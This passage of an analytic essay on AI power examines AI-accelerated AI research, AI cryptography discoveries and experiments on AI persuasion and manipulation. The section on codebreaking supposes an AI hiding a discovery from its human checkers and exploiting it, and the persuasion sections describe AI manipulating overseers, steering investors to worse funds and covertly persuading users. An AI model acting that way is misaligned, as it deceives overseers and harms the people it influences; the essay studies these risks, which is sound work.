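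It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. But the subtitle of their report, as listed by the Burning Glass Institute, attributes the loss of entry-level office openings to AI outright. The timing is a reason for caution, because GPT-4 was only a month old in April 2023 and few employers could have replaced many people with it by then. Extending the 2005 to 2019 trend in a straight line is also only one guess at what would have happened without AI.

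The entry-level figures point more clearly to AI as a cause. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average. In the economy as a whole, it barely changed. But some of the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, which could explain part of the drop.

RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It started with more than $500 million to help workers through automation, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the job count wrong. A count of jobs also measures bargaining power only indirectly. Pay, and how often office workers leave for better offers, would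 show more directly whether employers need them less.

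## Research: whether AI that does science gains power from it

Research could bring power in two ways. AI that did AI research could build better AI, which would then do the next round of research faster. AI could also discover something that changes what its holder can do, as the inventors of gunpowder and the atomic bomb did. Bostrom's list of superpowers includes both, as intelligence amplification and technology research. But the power need not go to whoever did the research. Richard Trevithick's steam engine helped make Britain powerful, but he gained very little from it.

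### The research feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at AI research act like extra researchers and produce still better AI systems. If the loop kept speeding up without new chips or staff, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*.

Whether it would keep speeding up depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems. At GovAI, a research institute, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

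$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, $R$ is the amount of research and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the return to research effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates others' work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time $A$ doubles, the same amount of research raises it by a smaller percentage, and that percentage shrinks faster when $\beta$ is larger.

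Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more research out of each chip, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of the software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, slows down if it is less, and continues at a steady percentage rate if the two are equal. Suppose the first doubling of $A$ takes a year. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 greater than $\beta$, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes a little over six months. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 less, the tenth takes more than 22 months. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's neutrons, a small difference can determine whether the process speeds up or slows down.

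Researchers cannot observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, but they can estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. On Tadepalli's figures, each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading developers grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07. He also collects earlier estimates.

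| Software studied | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing for acceleration anyway, which seems sensible.

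Some of these numbers may be too high. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff, but during the same years developers also gave their staff far more chips for experiments. Some of the progress he attributes to staff probably came from the chips. In an intelligence explosion the number of chips would stay fixed, so the same research effort might achieve less. Tadepalli says that his model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments.

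### One slow step

The simple model also assumes that AI does the entire job. Suppose instead that AI makes 80% of the work in a research project 100 times faster, while the other 20% takes as long as ever. The whole project then becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.2+\frac{0.8}{100}}\approx 4.8$$

times faster. If the 80% became a thousand times faster instead of a hundred, the total would only creep up to just under 5. Shrinking the slow part from 20% of the work to 10% would help much more, raising the total to about 9. So once AI is quick at most of a job, further speed is nearly worthless, and nearly everything depends on how soon AI can do the rest.

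Tadepalli builds this into a fuller version of his model, in which AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the others. For an explosion to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. The amount of research that software gets out of each chip must also grow quickly enough, because otherwise AI takes on more and more tasks with the same chips and does each of them more slowly. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both requirements were met in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough, but research per chip grew too slowly.

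Tadepalli warns that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs, so it is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations do show that growth in efficiency matters most among those inputs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's optimism about AI taking over human tasks deserves more doubt than he gives it. He bases it on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. In November 2026, Kinniment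 and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, four doublings would take a little over 14 months and leave people with less than 3% of the work they do today.

Task length alone doesn't seem to decide what AI can do, judging by records of AI at work inside OpenAI. By METR's measure, the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If only length mattered, a model with that horizon would rarely fail at three hours' work. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

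Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the best-known forecasts are far too aggressive. Real research is messier than a test with a checkable answer. But even if the forecasts overstate the horizon by a constant factor, it could still double every few months, and Tadepalli's model uses the doubling rather than the length. Naam's more damaging claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

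Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty. A model's horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to thirty with little real improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, is much harder. This casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on the latest part, because the horizons of leading models passed thirty minutes some time ago.

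### What the companies have measured

The most detailed evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

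The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's team is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica considers this significant despite the limits of the data.

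Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could attribute the whole rise to one unusually large jump. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to sustain. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

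Anthropic has its own threshold for this. Its safety policy says the company will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. The company has moved towards admitting this in stages:

- In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.
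- METR worked out from one of the private indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
- In early November, in the papers for its stock market flotation, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
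- In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

A doubling may not sound like much, but it implies a far larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it. (She is a colleague of the METR team, but she did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted parts.) An AI model improves because developers train it with more computation and because they find better methods. If both normally contribute equally and computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally,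 so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed:

$$\text{researcher speed-up}=3^2=9$$

Her full range is 4 to 9. She then raises it to roughly 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The agreement between these last two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra says her figure could be much too high or too low, and people judge their own speed badly. In a controlled trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their speed. Still, Cotra's calculation explains how researchers can feel many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

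It also shows why METR's finding does not settle whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. AI can raise the pace of research once without making it keep rising. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising while chips and staff stay fixed, and Anthropic's chips and staff have both been growing. One year of faster progress is good evidence that AI now contributes to AI research, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could keep the process going alone.

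Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had been rising steadily, and its newest model scored above the trend. The company attributed the higher score to more computation and organisational investment.

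A few weeks later, by contrast, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. But Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

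Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind might need AI's help just to maintain its old rate of progress, and AI would then be a major factor in every gain without speeding up progress. A faster release schedule doesn't prove faster progress, because a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps. The lab may also have changed quickly that autumn, or an executive promoting new models may put things more strongly than a safety report does.

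OpenAI's account falls between Anthropic's and DeepMind's. In September, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff write more code and run more experiments, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

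### Research that has to wait

Economists ask how much more output one more unit of labour or land would yield if nothing else changed. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes asking this about intelligence, and calls the answer the *marginal returns to intelligence*. The idea is the same as $\partial P/\partial c$, the rate at which power rises with cognitive ability, but applied to getting things done in general. He expects the returns to be high in some fields and low in others, because experiments take time, data are missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people impose rules, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

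Amodei, an optimist about this, expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles, and guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Even so, his country of geniuses would speed biology up only about tenfold, because the obstacles would cancel out most of its advantage.

A survey suggests that some scientists are already running into such obstacles. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 25% a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

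Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would let a scientist do the same work in 33 hours, which is about 1.2 times as fast, far short of ten times as fast. Google and Google DeepMind helped run the survey, and they have an interest in showing that AI saves time, though less of one in showing that hypotheses pile up. A backlog of hypotheses is not necessarily bad, because a laboratory that can choose the best ten ideas out of a hundred may learn more from each experiment than one that has only ten.

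AI can also replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold quickly predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out one at a time in the laboratory, often over months or years. But drugs designed with its help still have to go through trials in people.

Narayanan and Kapoor use delays like this one to argue that outside bottlenecks would remain even if AI improved itself. They are probably right about medicine, farming and most engineering, but their argument is much weaker for fields where a researcher needs little besides a computer. Mathematics, theoretical computer science, cryptography and much of software have almost no physical bottlenecks. AI research is mostly like these fields, except that its experiments need a great many chips.

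### Who controls a discovery

Mathematics should therefore be where AI gains the most from research, and its results in 2026 were extraordinary. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a very widely held assumption about hard problems is false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this and several other results from OpenAI in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The others include a proof that computers with very little memory gain nothing from using random numbers, and a method for multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible.

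OpenAI published these results, so, like the Riemann proof, they gave nobody much power over other people. A theorem about what computers cannot do is also useless as a weapon. OpenAI gained prestige and perhaps customers. Its AI gained no money or authority and had no say in whether the proofs were published.

Cryptography is different, because a secret method of breaking a code lets its owner read what others are trying to hide. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in July. It effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work.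 Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, so the discovery made future systems safer and gave nobody access to anything. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret and the US government had later adopted HAWK, the discovery could have been very valuable to the few people who knew about it.

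In a more serious case on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said that the public is in no immediate danger and that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which learned of the discovery from the US government, confirmed that it is real and concerns algorithms now in use.

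People at two companies, and the officials they chose to inform, decided what to do with these weaknesses. Banks, hospitals and most of the world's governments had no say, and still don't know exactly what to replace. So AI research shifted power here towards the people who control the best models. This case fits Davidson's worry about a small group with sole use of very capable AI better than the fear of a second species. The advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may well find them too, and there is less to attack as systems switch to the new standards.

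Human codebreakers have been in a similar position. British codebreakers could keep reading German messages during the Second World War because Germany never found out. Alan Turing did as much as anyone to break the Enigma cipher, but the government decided how to use the decoded messages. In October 1941 he and three colleagues had to write to Winston Churchill for more clerks and typists.

An AI could escape Turing's position more easily than he could. Turing could have done little with a decoded message on his own, but an AI with an internet connection might exploit a weakness within minutes of finding it. To keep a discovery to itself, the AI would have to hide it from the people who read its work. They have a good chance of noticing if they read and understand most of what it produces. That gets harder as AI produces more, and the scientists' backlogs suggest that checking is already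 among the slowest parts of research.

The slow human step in the bottleneck calculation is therefore often the step where people keep control. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Suppose those decisions make up the 20% that AI has not sped up. A laboratory where people still make them works 4.8 times as fast as before. A rival that let AI make them too, with the same hundredfold speedup, would work 100 times as fast as before, or about 21 times as fast as the first laboratory. At present the rival would mostly produce bad research quickly, because AI still chooses research directions poorly. If AI learns to choose well, a laboratory that leaves these decisions to people will fall far behind a rival that does not.

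## Persuasion: whether AI can move people better than people can

A laboratory will leave its decisions to AI only if the people in charge agree. An AI has no body and no legal standing, so it would also need people to plug in servers, sign leases and open bank accounts for it. It could pay people or trick them, but if it were persuasive enough, it could talk them into helping. It could also use that skill to influence the staff who check its work. Bostrom therefore lists social manipulation among the superpowers a superintelligent AI might have.

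In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They stressed self-interest because subjects in many persuasion tests had almost nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one evaluation they cited, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without an AI urging them.

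A fair test of the prediction therefore needs to use trained human persuaders, measure actions rather than opinions, and choose actions that require people to give up something they value. Most experiments so far meet only one or two of these conditions.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against some of the best arguers in the world. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, in which an AI or a person tried to persuade one of 6,923 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

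In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

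The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Everyone except the ordinary members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters and tournament finishers earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
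|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top finishers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

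The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. (The lead of 4.6 points comes from pooling AI's results across experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 behind after it.)

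Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human persuader who beat the AI. The best, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to people.

The canvassers change minds for a living, and half of them had held at least 10,000 such conversations, but they did no better than the tournament finishers. It therefore seems to matter little that debaters train to impress judges rather than to change a stranger's mind. A more serious limitation is that all the conversations took place in writing between strangers, which suits a language model. Experienced negotiators or politicians might do better, especially face to face.

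### Quantity more than quality

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To measure how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

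The limit seems to have worked mainly by reducing how much information the AI gave. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well they felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

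Word for word, AI argued about as well as a coached champion, but it could write more than five times as many words per reply, so its edge over the best debaters seems to lie in quantity. Running a million copies of an AI is also far easier than finding a second world champion. AI's edge over ordinary people comes partly from quality too, since even the slowed AI moved opinion about twice as far as they did.

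Narayanan and Kapoor left some room for a result like this when they wrote that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as "limited patience" in persuasion. Slow typing is a similar limitation, and trained people kept up with the AI once the experiment removed it. But it matters little for the question of power which human limitation gave AI its advantage, since someone who loses a vote because the other side answered every objection at five times the length has still lost it.

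A better defence of the prediction is that Narayanan and Kapoor made it about people with simple tools, and the experiment took away one that people normally have. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send far more claims per minute. But if an AI wrote those answers, the campaigner would be much like a chess player who plays every move a program recommends.

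### From opinions to actions

People give up nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, so Hackenburg and colleagues asked for money in their fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. So AI can also beat professionals at getting people to act. However, the sums were tiny, and a gift to charity is the kind of sacrifice that Narayanan and Kapoor discount.

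Signing a petition under your own name is a more political act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the results don't show whether AI does this better than a person would.

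The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. A strategy that mixed all the techniques produced the largest, 23.7 points.

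The experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because it tested only eight strategies and all of them worked fairly well at winning signatures. Still, AI's lead over debaters in changing opinions may not carry over to changing what people do. The donation experiment is better evidence on this question because it measured action directly.

Opinions shifted mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Anyone who wants to gain power may care more about existing supporters. A political movement grows when sympathisers start to act, and an AI that needed someone to rent it a server would do better to look for people who already liked the idea than to argue with sceptics.

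### Acting against one's own interest

An experiment at the University of Bayreuth comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction directly. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave investors 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, which they later converted into real pay. Each investor first decided how much of it to put into an index fund every period, then chose between two funds that followed the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and took 3%. If $x$ is the amount invested per period and $S$ is the growth of the index, the two funds end up worth

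$$(x-2)\times 0.91\times S\qquad\text{and}\qquad (x-6)\times 0.97\times S$$

These are equal when $x$ is about 66.7. However the market moves, the first fund is better for anyone investing less than that, and the second is better for anyone investing more. One choice is therefore a mistake, though few people would spot it at a glance.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. With advice from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small model, the share rose to 87% when researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the better fund and fell to 34% when they instructed it to promote the worse one. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's own and telling investors that the bank stood to gain from their choice made almost no difference. Human amateurs working for a commission were less effective. When they promoted the worse fund, 49% of investors still chose the better one.

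But the prediction is about trained people, and Greubel and colleagues also recruited 200 participants who said they worked as financial advisers. When these advisers promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% when chatbots promoted the worse fund. This 3.6-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance in this study. So AI was clearly better than amateurs at steering people into a bad choice, but it was not clearly better than professionals, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

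That is only weak support for them. With about 100 investors facing a professional who promoted the worse fund, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of ten points, and stronger models than GPT-5 mini might have done better. The stakes were also very low, since by the experiment's odds the worse fund never cost an investor more than about 9 pence on average. And investors only misjudged which fund served their interest; they didn't knowingly act against it. Fraudsters often rely on the same kind of mistake, so the test is relevant, but it doesn't show whether an AI could get a guard to open a door that he knows he should keep shut.

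*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a quiz that paid for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader chatted with people as they took the quiz. When the persuader's task was to mislead, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time with the AI and 35.4% with a person. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding but had no special training, so this again shows AI beating motivated amateurs. The AI's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. About half of the AI's advice was wrong, so quiz takers had good reason to stop following it.

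Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied manipulation, which it defined as influencing people by bypassing their reasoning, for instance through guilt or false urgency. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements, while a comparison group read flip cards that favoured one side. The model outperformed the cards most clearly in finance. It did worst in health, where one version was less effective than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

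Beating flip cards doesn't show whether AI can beat a trained person. The more useful finding is that, in the policy conversations, the model was about equally persuasive whether it was told to use manipulative tactics or only to promote a side, even though 30.3% of its replies contained such tactics in the first case and 8.8% in the second. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt tended to go with less persuasion. Together with the debaters' results, this suggests that AI's advantage comes from supplying a lot of plausible information rather than from special knowledge of human weaknesses. That is only partly reassuring, because people are less likely to be on their guard against someone who seems to be informing them.

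### Getting people to listen

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through the persuasion. In ordinary life, most people ask a chatbot about recipes or work and don't want a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under those ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 participants spend four weeks getting used to it.

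For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

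The hidden persuader had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention. Yet the researchers had picked a subject close to everyday worries about money and work, and had added features partway through to encourage talk about the economy.

Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on users who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. That fits the finding that AI persuades through volume. Users were also more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

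Velez and colleagues kept their hidden instructions mild, and point out that a company could train a model specifically to persuade, or tilt its answers on many subjects at once. That might work better, but it would also give outside auditors more to find. Their experiment is good evidence that nobody can easily change millions of people's minds through a chatbot's passing remarks. It is weaker evidence about an AI that argues openly with a few people who have to read what it writes, such as officials who use its advice every day.

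For a whole electorate, the effect depends on how many people have such a conversation. Suppose that one voter in twenty does, and that each is as easy to move as the participants were. Support then shifts by

$$0.05\times 21\approx 1\text{ percentage point}$$

That is enough to decide a close referendum, but few people seem to seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude during a week in late September 2026. Most voters also have firmer views about candidates than about basic income. In the paper on the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to check more strictly who is sending messages as AI becomes more powerful, which could also keep a persuasive system from reaching the people it was meant to influence.

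### Rivals, trust and time

Even a persuader with an attentive audience may face an equally good opponent. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI-written arguments on both sides of an issue cancel out. Two parties in an election might well hire the same model. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind the model would then gain leverage over both, since it could decide which positions the model will argue for. The arguments also can't cancel out unless somebody speaks for the other side. Nobody did in the Bayreuth experiment, and a clerk who asks one assistant for advice may not hear a second opinion either.

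In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon thinks AI is unlikely to influence election results much in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions. This loss of trust would weaken the people who run those institutions without giving AI any authority.

Trust in AI seems to depend on its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. In the quiz, an AI that was often wrong also lost influence. People can therefore protect themselves against a system that regularly misleads them. They would be more vulnerable to one that gave excellent advice for a year and then made a single harmful recommendation, though no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

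The experiments with debaters and canvassers matched participants only with strangers. A family doctor or a colleague of twenty years already has the trust that an AI would have to earn, so AI's lead might shrink or disappear against someone the listener knows. Labeling messages as coming from AI seems to offer less protection, since the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labels did not make messages less persuasive.

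Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An AI could repeat its attempts at little cost, but nobody knows whether the effects would build up. In the eight-week experiment, users whose conversations gave the AI more openings to persuade them heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

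Persuasion does not always need to last, though. Once a minister has signed a contract or an engineer has given away a password, it makes little difference whether they later change their minds. An organisation can guard against this by requiring a second signature or a waiting period for important decisions, so that a persuader has to convince more than one person or keep someone convinced for longer. A second signature protects much less if both people take advice from the same AI.

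## Forecasting and planning: whether AI can see further ahead

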